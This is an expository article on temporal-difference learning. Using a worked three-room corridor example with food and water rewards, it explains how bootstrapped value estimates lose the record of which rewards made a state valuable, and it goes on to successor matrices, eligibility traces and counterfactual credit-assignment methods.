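# Temporal-difference bootstrapping and the loss of provenance in cached state values

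## Rewards, values and temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a method for estimating how much reward a computer program can expect from each situation it may meet. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score instead of worked examples of the right behaviour. Arthur Samuel's checkers program and a few other systems used versions of the method before Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, proved that it converges in some special cases. Sutton also argued that for most real prediction problems it needs less memory than conventional methods and predicts more accurately. Neuroscientists later found that dopamine neurons fire in a pattern much like the method's error signal, so the same equations are now used to explain animal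 learning as well as in engineering.

Temporal-difference learning keeps one number for each situation and computes it from the numbers of the situations that follow. The number does not include its provenance, which is the record of which later rewards, or what kind of reward, made the situation worth reaching.

### States, rewards and returns

The learner, called an agent, may be a program, a robot or an animal. At each step it is in a state s, takes an action a, and receives a reward r and a next state s′ from its environment. It picks actions according to its policy, which gives the probability of each action in every state. The standard theory makes the Markov assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

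A reward is a single number that the agent receives at one step. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) uses a small grid on which the agent loses 1 for every ordinary step, loses 100 for walking off a cliff and gains 50 for reaching the goal. In the learning rule, a fall differs from an ordinary step only in the size of the loss.

The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

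G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and Jensen gives three interpretations of it. The agent may value earlier rewards more. Or each step may carry a probability of 1 − γ that the episode ends, so distant rewards should count for less because the agent may never reach them. Or γ may just be a technical device that makes learning less noisy, which fits best with the common practice of evaluating trained agents without a discount.

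Murphy (2024) illustrates the effect of γ in *Reinforcement Learning* with three states in a column above an exit that gives a reward of 1. When γ is 0, only the last step before the exit has any value. When γ is 1, an agent in the middle state has no reason to prefer down to up, because going up first and coming back later earns the same total. When γ is 0.9, going down from the middle state is worth 0.9 and going up about 0.73, so the agent heads for the exit.

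The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state if the agent follows its policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The environment supplies a reward at each step, but the agent has to estimate value, which is a forecast of the rewards over all later steps. A state that gives no reward can therefore have a high value if it leads to rewards later.

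The forecast also depends on the policy. On Jensen's grid, squares beside the cliff have low values under a random policy, even when close to the goal, because the agent keeps falling off. Under the best policy, every square has a high value.

### The Bellman equation

Returns at neighbouring steps have a simple relation. The return from now on equals the reward on this step plus γ times the return from the next step on:

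G(t) = r(t) + γG(t+1)

Averaging both sides over everything that may happen gives the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s) V(s′)

Here r(s) is the average reward on a step out of s, p(s′ | s) is the probability, under the policy, that s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state is the expected reward on leaving it plus the expected discounted value of the next state. The equation replaces an endless series of rewards with a relation between a state and its possible successors. Each state has one such equation, and as long as γ is below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies them all.

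Jensen stresses that only the true values satisfy the Bellman equations. Estimates during learning generally don't, and TD learning uses the size of the mismatch to correct the estimates.

### Three ways to estimate a value

Suppose the policy stays fixed and the agent only has to find V. The most obvious approach is to try it and take an average. Monte Carlo estimation lets an episode run to its end, adds up the discounted rewards that actually followed a state, and shifts the estimate for that state towards the total:

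V(s) ← V(s) + α [G − V(s)]

The learning rate α (alpha) is a small fraction that sets how far one observation moves the estimate. The target G contains only rewards the agent actually received. Murphy names two drawbacks. The agent cannot update anything until the episode is over, and G varies widely between episodes because it sums many rewards that depend on chance.

An agent can plan without new experience if it has a model, which gives the probability of each next state and the expected reward. It can then solve the Bellman equations directly as a set of linear equations. Murphy writes the solution as v = (I − γT)⁻¹r, where v and r are vectors of the state values and rewards, T is the matrix of transition probabilities and I is the identity matrix. Alternatively, the agent can start from any guess of the values and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Each full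 sweep reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size.

The problem with the model is its size. A full table of transitions between S states has S² entries, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, while TD learning stores only S values. For ten thousand states, that is a hundred million entries compared with ten thousand values.

TD learning takes sampled experience from the Monte Carlo method and the Bellman equation from planning. After a single step from s to s′ with reward r, it makes this change:

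V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The quantity in brackets, the TD error, is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. It is positive when the step turns out better than the estimate at s implied, negative when it turns out worse, and zero on average once the values satisfy the Bellman equation. The agent can update its estimate after a single transition, without a model or waiting for the episode to end, and can then discard the transition.

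The target r + γV(s′) contains V(s′), which is an estimate and may be a poor one. Bootstrapping means updating one estimate towards a target that contains another. Unlike Monte Carlo estimation, planning by repeated sweeps also bootstraps, but it gets the rewards and transitions from an explicit model.

When an agent learns its value estimates from one another, they converge to the correct values if it stores a separate number for every state, every state keeps coming up, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. That guarantee disappears when a neural network produces the values. Murphy attributes this to the update treating its target as a constant, although the target depends on the same network weights that the update is changing. Unlike ordinary error reduction, the procedure does not follow the slope of any fixed measure of error, and it can diverge.

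Monte Carlo, planning and TD methods can all arrive at the same table of values, but their updates use different information. A Monte Carlo update uses the full series of rewards that followed the state, a planning update uses a model of which states lead to which, and a TD update uses only one reward and the stored value of the next state.

### From values to actions

State values alone are not enough to act on. To pick an action, the agent must also work out where each action leads, and for that it needs at least a model that reaches one step ahead. Action values remove the need. The agent looks up Q(s, a) for each action open to it and takes the one with the largest number. Q-learning is the TD method that learns these numbers:

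Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The max selects the action a′ with the highest estimated value in the next state. The target therefore estimates the return from choosing the best action by the agent's current estimates from s′ onwards, whatever the agent actually does next. This lets Q-learning estimate the values of the best policy while the agent is still exploring, or from records of another system's behaviour. With a separate entry for each state and action, the estimates converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate decreases suitably over time.

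Other systems have two parts, a critic that estimates values and an actor that holds the policy and chooses the actions. In a common version, the TD error trains both. It corrects the critic's estimate, and it makes the action just taken more likely if the error was positive and less likely if it was negative. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, note that only the policy ultimately determines what the agent does in such a system, but that the agent has to learn the values to learn the best policy.

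### Cached values and tree search

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, a journal article by Daw, Niv and Dayan from the same year, calls this kind of storage caching. For each situation or action, the agent stores "a scalar summary of its long-run future value", that is, a single number. Cached values take little computation to use because the agent only has to look them up, but they are "divorced from the outcomes themselves".

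The alternative in their account is tree search, which plans at the moment of choice. The agent starts from its current state, uses a model to follow each possible action to its consequences, then follows the actions possible there, and continues until it can compare whole courses of action. The article illustrates both methods with one small task. A hungry rat presses a lever, which drops a food pellet into a tray called the magazine, and then enters the magazine to get the food.

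The task can be drawn as a tree of named situations. Pressing leads to "food delivered", entering the magazine from there leads to "food obtained", and the other choices lead to no reward. A cache instead holds four numbers, one for each action in each situation. At the start, pressing is worth 1 and entering the magazine is worth 0. Once the food has dropped, entering is worth 1 and pressing is worth 0.

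The tree and the cache favour the same actions during training, but only the tree represents food as an outcome of those actions. If the food became worthless, an agent searching the tree could change its choice at once, while an agent relying on the cache would keep making the same choice until new experience corrected the cached values. Psychologists test animals for this difference.

The branches in a tree search multiply with every step, so a deep search takes a lot of time and memory and creates more opportunities for error. Caching amounts to storing the results that a search would have produced, which makes it faster but less flexible. Many systems combine the two, searching a few steps ahead and then using cached values for the branches they leave unexplored.

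The contrast between the two pictures depends on what the model contains. In their book chapter, Daw and colleagues divide a full model of the world into transitions (what leads where), outcomes (such as which food is at which place) and utilities (how desirable each outcome is at present, which for food changes with hunger). They observe that reinforcement learning normally merges the last two into one function from states to rewards. A planner that used this function instead of separate outcomes and utilities could find its way to a reward without representing the reward as food.

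Some information can be lost before learning begins, when someone converts outcomes into reward numbers. Cached values can also be learned without bootstrapping. A Monte Carlo learner still ends up with one number per state, even though it processes the whole series of rewards to compute it.

### A corridor with three kinds of exit

Three rooms in a row, A, B and C, are enough to illustrate the problem. The agent starts in A and can only move forward, to B, then to C, then out through an exit, which ends the episode. The first two steps give a reward of 0, the step through the exit gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

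This world has three versions. The reward at the exit is food in the first, water in the second, and either food or water at random in the third. The reward function counts either as 1. States A, B and C look the same in all three versions. The correct value of A is also the same, 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, because the reward comes two steps after the move out of A and is multiplied by 0.9 for each step.

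Someone who knew the rules of the corridor could work back from the 0.81 stored at A to a reward of 1 at the exit, but could not tell whether that reward was food or water. With only the number, they could not distinguish a reward of 0.81 on the next step from a reward of 1 two steps after that. The agent moves towards A in all of these cases if it has the choice. Whether it has any representation of what makes A worth reaching depends on what else it stores, and on whether the learning rule ever received that information.

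## How a bootstrapped update passes worth back and drops its source

### The corridor, episode by episode

Suppose a TD learner walks the three-room corridor with a learning rate α of 0.5 and every stored value starting at 0. In the first episode, the steps from A to B and from B to C change nothing, because neither brings a reward and the values of B and C are still 0. The step from C through the exit brings a reward of 1. V(C) was 0, so the TD error is 1 and V(C) rises by half of that, to 0.5.

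In the second episode, V(A) stays at 0 again. B now leads to a room with a value of 0.5, so its target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and V(B) rises to 0.225. V(A) first changes in the third episode, when its target is 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.2025 and it rises to half of that, 0.10125. The last column of the table gives A's value for a Monte Carlo learner with the same learning rate.

| After episode | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | V(A), Monte Carlo |
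|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.6075 |
| 3 | 0.10125 | 0.45 | 0.875 | 0.70875 |
| 4 | 0.25313 | 0.61875 | 0.9375 | 0.75938 |
| 10 | 0.76570 | 0.89033 | 0.99902 | 0.80921 |
| Limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |

Worth moves back one room per episode, whereas the Monte Carlo learner updates all three rooms as soon as the first episode ends. Jensen plots the same backward movement on the cliff grid, where the TD error starts at the goal and appears at earlier and earlier steps as training continues. Daw and colleagues consider the delay a disadvantage of caching, because a tree search can immediately use new experience at every state.

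The table is identical whether the exit gives food, water or a random mixture, because each outcome enters the update as a 1.

An outside observer could track how much of each state's value came from food and how much from water. Suppose that in the mixed world the exit gives food, then water, then food. After three episodes, all of A's 0.10125 comes from the first food (1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5), because nothing from the later exits has reached A yet. B's 0.45 is half from food and half from water. C's 0.875 is 0.625 from food and 0.25 from water. The agent's table doesn't record these splits, which change with every episode.

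Researchers still use learners of this kind to model animals. In *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) put two foragers on a line of sites with a small reward at one end and a larger one, R, at the other. Each forager stores one value per site and overwrites it completely at each update (a learning rate of 1). Once a forager has found the far reward, values spread back from it one site at a time, shrinking by a factor of γ per site. The forager can then find its way by comparing the values of neighbouring sites.

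Foragers that meet at a reward split it. A forager that reaches the far end alone can stay and collect the reward R on every later step, so it stores a value of R/(1 − γ) there. One that has to share stores half as much. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 5 shared with one competitor and a reward of 2.5 collected alone both give a stored value of 25. The next site then gets 0.9 × 25 = 22.5 in both cases, and a forager can't tell from that value whether the reward was small or shared.

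### Loss by summing and loss by bootstrapping

Two separate steps remove the source of a value, and only one of them is peculiar to TD learning.

The first is addition, which loses the identity of the outcomes even without bootstrapping. If the step out of B gives a drink of water worth 0.5 and the exit still gives food worth 1, the return from A is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.26. A Monte Carlo learner moves V(A) towards 1.26, and once it has done the sum, it cannot tell that 0.45 of the total came from water.

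Still, the Monte Carlo learner has the full record of the episode, so a programmer could track food and water separately by adding a second running total. The TD learner at A has only a reward of 0 and the number stored at B.

The exit has little to do with the update at A. If we remove the agent from the corridor as soon as it enters B in the third episode of the original run, V(A) still rises to 0.10125. If we start B at an arbitrary 0.5 instead of 0, V(A) rises to 0.225 on the first step, before the agent has received any reward.

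The effect can be stronger than a delay. Suppose the agent has started from A only once, and the exit was empty. It has started from B nine times and received a reward of 1 each time. A Monte Carlo learner values A at 0, the only return observed from there. A TD learner that replays these ten episodes until its estimates settle values C at 0.9, B at 0.81 and A at 0.729. All of A's value comes from episodes in which the agent never visited A, so the episode in which it did visit A would not reveal the source. Bootstrapping is meant to use experience from elsewhere in this way. If the Markov assumption holds, the TD estimate is the more sensible one, because what happens after B does not depend on where the agent was before.

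A bootstrapped update passes back whatever the next state stores. If B stored one number for food and another for water, the same update could pass both to A and keep them separate. When B stores only one number, A can receive only one, so labels added to the rewards at the exit would not reach A unless the stored values carried them too.

### Visits multiplied by rewards

The missing breakdown is in the matrix form of the Bellman equations. With P for the transition probabilities under the current policy (Murphy's T), V = r + γPV, or

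(I − γP)V = r

The solution that a planner can compute directly is then

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r = M r

Jensen also writes M, the successor matrix, as the series I + γP + γ²P² + …. The entry of Pᵗ in row s and column j is the probability that an agent in s will be in j after t steps. M(s, j) is therefore the expected number of visits to j from s onwards, with a visit after t steps weighted by γᵗ. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the idea and argued that a learner should treat two states as similar to the extent that similar states follow them.

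*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes the identity as a change in the order of work: first count the expected visits to each state, then add up the rewards over those visits. Written out for one state, it is

V(s) = M(s, 1) r(1) + M(s, 2) r(2) + … + M(s, S) r(S)

Each term M(s, j) r(j) is the share of V(s) due to state j. In the corridor, A's row of M is (1, 0.9, 0.81), for visiting A now, B one step later and C two steps later. The original rewards are (0, 0, 1), so the shares are 0, 0 and 0.81, and the whole value is due to C. With the drink at B, the rewards are (0, 0.5, 1) and the shares are 0, 0.45 and 0.81, but the critic stores only their sum, 1.26.

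These shares give only part of a value's provenance, because they identify states but not kinds of reward. If the exit gives food or water at random, the share due to C is 0.81 in either case, and splitting it requires two reward vectors, one for food and one for water, with M multiplied by each. The shares also don't record delay. An entry of 0.81 in M may represent a visit that is certain to happen two steps from now or a 90 per cent chance of a visit on the next step.

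An agent can learn M by a TD rule, which Jensen gives in this form for every state j after a step from s to s′:

M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + α [1(s = j) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)]

The term 1(s = j) is 1 if s and j are the same state and 0 otherwise. This rule bootstraps just as the rule for V does. On the corridor, with α = 0.5 and all entries starting at 0, M(A, C) takes the values 0, 0 and 0.10125 over the first three episodes, exactly like V(A), but the entry now has a label, C.

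Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, trained a table of discounted future visits alongside the table of Q-values, with matching updates. They proved that if both tables start at zero and each reward depends only on the current state and action, multiplying the visits by the rewards gives every Q-value at every stage of training, even while the Q-values are still wrong. The proof covers both Q-learning and Monte Carlo learning.

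Yau and colleagues used tables of visits to examine two blackjack players, one well trained and one trained on a small, fixed set of past hands. The poorly trained player stuck too early. Its table overstated how often taking another card would end in going bust, so the error was in the predicted futures behind its Q-values. The Q-values alone would have shown only that it rated taking another card poorly. However, Yau and colleagues had to collect the visits during training, and such a table is at least as large as a full table of transitions.

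### Many worlds behind one set of values

The finished values alone are not enough to work out the shares afterwards. For any transition matrix P, setting r = (I − γP)V gives a reward vector that makes the same V exactly right. All four worlds below have the values 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for A, B and C, with γ = 0.9.

| What happens | Reward per step in A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leads to B, B to C, C to the exit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
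| Every room leads straight to the exit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A leads to C; B and C lead to the exit | −0.09 | 0 .9 | 1 |
| The agent stays in its room for ever | 0.081 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

In the second world, the rooms are unrelated. In the third, leaving A carries a small penalty, and A's value does not depend on B. In the fourth, there is no exit, and the agent receives a small, steady reward wherever it is. A critic that has converged in any of these worlds stores the same three numbers.

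Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a related result for agents that earn a bonus for keeping their choices random. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. If the transitions, the discount factor and the agent's policy are fixed, then for any value function, exactly one reward function produces both that policy and those values. The value function can be chosen freely because, with n states and k actions, the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent facts about the n × k rewards. That leaves n unknowns, which correspond to the n state values.

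The same theorem also shows that someone who knows the policy, the transitions and the discount factor can determine the rewards from the values. The corridor equation likewise gives r when P is known. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that even a mild mistake about the discount factor or the transitions can lead to very large errors in rewards inferred from behaviour. Similar mistakes can distort rewards computed from values. If γ is taken to be 0.8 instead of 0.9 in the corridor, the equation gives rewards of 0.09 in A and 0.1 in B, where there are none.

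Under certain conditions, the transitions can be recovered from the values. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, assumes that the rewards and the discount factor are known, that each action always leads to the same next state, and that no two states have the same value. Subtracting the reward from Q(s, a) and dividing by γ then gives the value of the next state, which identifies it. For A in the corridor, this gives (0.81 − 0) / 0.9 = 0.9, and only room B has that value.

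The method tolerates some error in the values. In the corridor, where the closest two values are 0.81 and 0.9, Adamczyk's bound allows estimates to be off by up to about 0.021, and the run above gets that close in its twelfth episode. In a small test with values computed to high precision, the method predicted every next state correctly. So a critic's values can hold a good deal of information about which states lead to which. But recovering that information with Adamczyk's method requires knowing the rewards, which are what a search for provenance is trying to find.

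Even an observer who knows the world fully may be unable to tell from an agent's values which route it will take. Yau and colleagues give an undiscounted example with two branches, each with one ending worth 2 and one worth 1. The start is worth 2 by either branch, so its value doesn't show which good ending the agent is heading for. They conclude that explaining an agent's intended outcome after training is impossible in general. The example supports a narrower claim, because it depends on a tie between two best policies. Where there is one best route and the transitions are known, an observer can find where the agent is heading by following the highest Q-values forward.

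### When one number is enough

The agent in the corridor mainly uses V(A) to compare A with other rooms. Suppose A is the first room on one branch of a fork, and the other branch leads through four rooms to water worth 1. The first of those four rooms, D, has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The agent goes to A, which has the higher value, and this is the right choice as long as food and water are both worth 1.

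Then the agent eats its fill somewhere else and becomes thirsty. Food is now worth 0 to it and water is still worth 1, so the correct values are 0 for A and 0.729 for D, but the stored values are still 0.81 and 0.729. Nothing in the stored values shows that A's came from food, so the agent has no basis for lowering A's value and leaving D's unchanged, and it goes to A.

New experience corrects the error at the pace shown in the table above. With α at 0.5, the first trip to the unwanted food lowers C to 0.5 and leaves A and B unchanged. The second lowers B to 0.675 and leaves A at 0.81. A falls only on the third trip, to 0.70875, which is just under D, so the agent then turns the other way.

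In the simulations by Daw and colleagues, a caching learner that discovers by direct experience that a food has lost its worth lowers the value of the final state. The values of earlier actions stay the same until the agent takes those actions again and reaches the result, so finding out about the food beforehand would not at first change whether it takes them.

One could reasonably object to calling this a loss. The agent aims to maximise expected return, and Q(s, a) is the expected return. If two actions have the same Q-value, where their worth comes from cannot make one a better choice than the other. In statistical terms, the Q-values are sufficient for the decision.

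Dropping the source is correct as long as the agent's circumstances stay fixed. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) show this exactly in *Reward Bases*, using a model of hunger and thirst. In the model, total reward is a weighted sum of separate rewards such as food and water, and the animal's needs set the weights. While the weights stay constant, learning a value for each kind of reward and taking their weighted sum gives the same result as ordinary TD learning on the total, so an agent that kept the sources apart would make the same choices as one that did not.

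The argument fails once the weights change. The food corridor and the water corridor from the start of the run have identical stored values. When thirst replaces hunger, the correct values become (0, 0, 0) for the food corridor and remain (0.81, 0.9, 1) for the water corridor. No rule that uses only the stored numbers can produce both answers, because its input is the same in both cases. The Q-values that were sufficient for choosing under the old weights are therefore not enough to work out the new values.

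A change in a single reward causes the same problem on a smaller scale. If the reward at state j rises by some amount, V(s) should rise by M(s, j) times that amount, but a critic that stores only the sum doesn't have M(s, j). An agent with the successor matrix can multiply M by the new rewards at once. Jensen tested this on the cliff grid by moving the goal after 40 episodes and putting a small penalty in its old place. The agent with a successor matrix adapted quickly once it had the new rewards, while the plain TD agent did not.

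The policy must also stay fixed, because M counts the visits the agent will make if it keeps behaving as it does now. Jensen shows this with an agent that had learned to turn right at the start, towards a moderate reward. When a large reward appeared in the bottom left corner, the agent multiplied the new reward vector by M and still turned right. Under its old policy, it would almost never have reached that corner, even after a left turn, so M gave the corner almost no weight. Knowing the shares of the old value was not enough to find the new best plan, because that plan led somewhere the old policy rarely went.

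A single value per state is still sufficient if hunger and thirst count as part of the state. The agent then keeps one value for being in A while hungry and another for being in A while thirsty. With ten levels of hunger and ten of thirst, the three rooms need 300 values instead of 3, and the agent has to learn each one from experience in that condition or from similar conditions it has met. An agent that has never been thirsty has only its starting guesses for the thirsty values.

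## What eligibility traces and multi-step returns record

One-step TD learning needs three episodes to move any worth from the corridor's exit back to room A. Eligibility traces shorten the delay by giving the agent a memory of where it has just been. Each state s has a second number beside its value, the trace e(s), which starts every episode at 0. On each step the agent lets all the traces fade and then adds 1 to the trace of the state it is in:

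e(s) ← γλ e(s) for every state, then e(s) ← e(s) + 1 for the current state

The setting λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. The agent computes the TD error δ as before, but applies it to every state in proportion to its trace:

V(s) ← V(s) + α δ e(s)

This method is TD(λ). When λ is 0, only the current state has a trace, and the rule is ordinary one-step TD.

### The first episode again

In the first episode in the corridor, α is 0.5 and all values start at 0. If λ is 0.5, each step multiplies the existing traces by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. When the agent leaves through the exit, C has a trace of 1, B has 0.45 and A has 0.2025. The TD error is 1, so the values of C, B and A rise to 0.5, 0.225 and 0.10125. If λ is 1, the traces are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the values rise to 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405, the same as a Monte Carlo learner's.

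The traces determine how much credit each earlier state gets. They contain no information about the reward, and would have been the same if there had been no reward at the exit.

If the step out of B again gives a drink worth 0.5, and λ is 1, the drink raises V(A) by 0.225 in the first episode, and one step later the food raises it by another 0.405. An observer watching the updates could tell the two increases apart because they happen at different times. After the episode, V(A) is 0.63, and the traces are reset to 0 for the next one.

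In the second episode of the original corridor with λ at 0.5, the three steps give TD errors of 0.10125, 0.225 and 0.5. After weighting by A's trace, each error raises V(A) by 0.050625. Two thirds of A's gain therefore comes from the values already stored at B and C, on steps without reward.

Traces are also short-lived. *Predecessor Features* (2022) describes a trace as "a temporary record of recently experienced events". With a fading factor of 0.45, a state's trace falls below 0.0004 within ten steps. Traces rely on the assumption that events close together in time are more likely to be cause and effect, which Daley, Machado and White (2024) call the recency heuristic in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*. This is a reasonable guess when the agent has no other information about what caused a reward.

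### Observed rewards against stored estimates

Traces have an equivalent description in terms of targets. An n-step return adds up n observed rewards and then uses a stored value for everything after them:

G⁽ⁿ⁾ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

For room A, the one-step return is 0.9 V(B), the two-step return is 0.81 V(C), and the three-step return is 0.81, which comes entirely from the reward at the exit. The λ-return is a weighted average of all of these:

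G^λ = (1 − λ) [G⁽¹⁾ + λG⁽²⁾ + λ²G⁽³⁾ + …]

If the episode ends, all the remaining weight goes to the complete return. The table gives the undiscounted weights in A's target and A's value after one episode.

| λ | Weight on V(B) | Weight on V(C) | Weight on the exit reward | V(A) after episode 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10125 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.32805 |
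| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.405 |

A reward k steps later has weight λᵏ in the λ-return. Even at λ = 0.9, a reward a hundred steps away has a weight of about 0.00003, and nearly all the remaining weight goes to the values stored for the states in between. A high λ therefore links a state only weakly to a distant reward.

At λ = 1 there is no bootstrapping, because the stored values of later states cancel across the TD errors. A's update adds V(B) on the step into B and subtracts it, at the same weight, on the step out. By the end of the episode, only the observed rewards and A's own old value are left, so every change to V(A) comes from rewards that followed a visit to A.

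Setting λ to 1 removes the loss of provenance caused by bootstrapping, but rewards from food and water are still added into one sum, which doesn't record how much came from each.

The match between traces and λ-returns is exact in the corridor, where the agent visits each room only once per episode. In general, ordinary TD(λ) approximates the match only when the learning rate is small. *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (van Seijen, Mahmood and colleagues, 2015) describes a version that matches exactly at every step and any learning rate, with little extra computation. It uses λ-returns that are cut off at the current step and extended as new data arrive. This makes the estimates more faithful to the chosen λ, but does not label them with their sources.

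Giving credit only to states a fixed number of steps back can make value estimates diverge, even if the designer knows that rewards arrive after that delay. Daley and colleagues tested the simplest form of this, in which a state learns only from the TD error one step later. They used two states, no rewards and γ = 0.9, with the agent staying in its state 40 per cent of the time. The correct values are both 0, but the two estimates diverge unless they start out equal. Each full expected update multiplies the gap between them by about 1.21. The recency heuristic is a crude theory of causes, but methods that obey it are guaranteed to converge under the usual tabular conditions.

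### Traces that last longer than an episode

Some methods learn an average trace and keep it. *Source Traces for Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) proposes source traces, which cover the states that could have led to the current one. A state's source trace is its column in the successor matrix. For C, this column is (0.81, 0.9, 1), with one entry for each room the agent might have come from.

*Expected Eligibility Traces* (2020) shows the practical difference between ordinary and learned traces. If the agent starts an episode in B, an ordinary trace can pass credit only to B and C. A learned trace can also update A, because earlier episodes passed through A on the way to C.

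Such a trace can persist after training because the agent stores it as a prediction. But like the successor matrix, it identifies states rather than kinds of reward.

### A separate trace for each kind of reward

*Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh, Young and colleagues, 2024) presents Chunked-TD, which replaces the fixed λ with the probability a learned model gave to the observed transition. If that probability is 1, the traces fade only by γ, and the learner behaves like Monte Carlo. If it is low, the traces shrink sharply and the learner relies on stored values instead. A very bad model only moves the method back towards one-step TD.

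The weakness is that a surprise can shrink the trace even when it doesn't affect the reward. Suppose the corridor's exit gives food or water at random and the model must predict which. Each outcome has a probability of 0.5, so A's trace at the exit is 0.405 instead of 0.81, even though the reward is 1 either way.

Ramesh and colleagues address this with a factored version that keeps a separate Q-table and trace for each component of the reward. Each trace fades according to how predictable its component is. They tested it on a 100-step task in which the agent must pick up a key on the first step and open a door near the end to reach a treasure worth 0.01. Four random distractors each give a reward of 0.0025 whenever they are on.

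The factored learner missed the treasure in 669 of 5,000 episodes on average. Learners with a fixed λ, or with one shared trace, missed it in 1,881 or more, and their results varied greatly between runs. The random actions that the agents had to take could explain nearly all of the factored learner's misses. They would account for about 668 if the exploration rate fell linearly over the first 500 episodes.

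All the learners in this comparison, including those that failed, kept a separate table for each reward component. These tables preserve the link between a value and a kind of reward after training, while the separate traces let the learners find the correct values quickly. The agent still acts on the sum of its tables. The environment also had to supply rewards already split into components, which Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge is a strong requirement.

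### Crediting an action in hindsight

A different approach gives up time as the measure of relevance and asks how much an action changed the chance of what happened later. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, train a model h(a | s, s′) to estimate the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it later reached s′. They compare this with π(a | s), the probability that the policy chooses a in s to begin with. The ratio of the two weights each later reward:

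Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ Σ γᵏ (h(a | s, sₖ) / π(a | s)) rₖ ]

E stands for the average over episodes under the current policy, and the sum runs over all later steps k. In the basic version, h also depends on k. A ratio of 1 means the action made no difference to reaching that state. To compare the action with the policy's average behaviour, the method subtracts 1 from the ratio, so the irrelevant reward drops out.

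Suppose an agent at a fork goes left or right with equal probability, and only the left branch leads to food worth 1. Every agent that reaches the food must have gone left, so h is 1 and the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2. The delay to the food does not affect that ratio. In one of Harutyunyan and colleagues' experiments, all the states between the first choice and its consequence looked alike. A learner that bootstrapped from those states could not learn good values, but hindsight credit linked the final state directly to the choice.

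This does link a particular later state to a particular earlier action, but the method multiplies it by the reward and sums the results, so Q(s, a) is again a single number. The model h is a separate object, and Harutyunyan and colleagues state that the agent never acts on it.

Conditioning on states can also give an action credit for a reward the agent would have received anyway. Suppose each branch of the fork also contains a drink worth 0.5, in a different room. The room on the left still gives a ratio of 2, so going left gets credit for its drink, even though going right would have led to an equal one. These errors cancel over many episodes, but they make each update noisy.

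Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, show that the noise can be as bad as in REINFORCE, a basic policy-learning method that credits each action with the return that follows it. This happens whenever every sequence of actions ends in a different state. Their alternative, counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), conditions on the rewarding outcome u instead:

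w(s, a, u) = p(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

At the fork, w is 1 for going left and getting food. It is 0 for going left and getting a drink, since half the agents that got a drink had gone left. In a version of the key-and-door task with apples as distractors, state-conditioned hindsight credit assignment gave picking up the key credit even for the apples. COCOA could learn that the key was irrelevant to the apples.

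The identity of a reward matters in COCOA because the method needs some description of the outcome. One variant uses only the size of the reward. It did noticeably worse when Meulemans and colleagues gave the treasure the same reward as one of the apples, because the two then had the same description. A second variant, which described rewarding objects by features from a learned reward model, kept working well.

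Extra detail about a reward can make updates noisier, because it separates outcomes that the learner could have treated as equivalent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with exact coefficients, using only the size of the reward gives the least noisy updates. If the only goal is a good policy for the present rewards, this is a statistical reason to discard everything about a reward except its size.

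COCOA multiplies each coefficient by its reward and uses the sum to update the policy. The finished policy contains no list of contributions. A developer could save the network that estimates the coefficients and query it later, but its estimates depend on the policy, so they go out of date as the policy changes.

Even a perfect set of coefficients would not explain a state's value. In the corridor, the agent can only move forward, so every action has a contribution of 0, yet state A still has a value of 0.81. These methods explain why one action was better than another, which is a narrower question than where a state's value comes from.

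### Newer counterfactual methods

Credit assigned in hindsight can still confuse the agent's skill with luck. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) replay an episode with some actions replaced, keeping the same chance events wherever the replay stays on the original path. They average each action's effect over many combinations of replacements. The credits add up to the difference between the agent's original return and the return of a replay with all the actions replaced.

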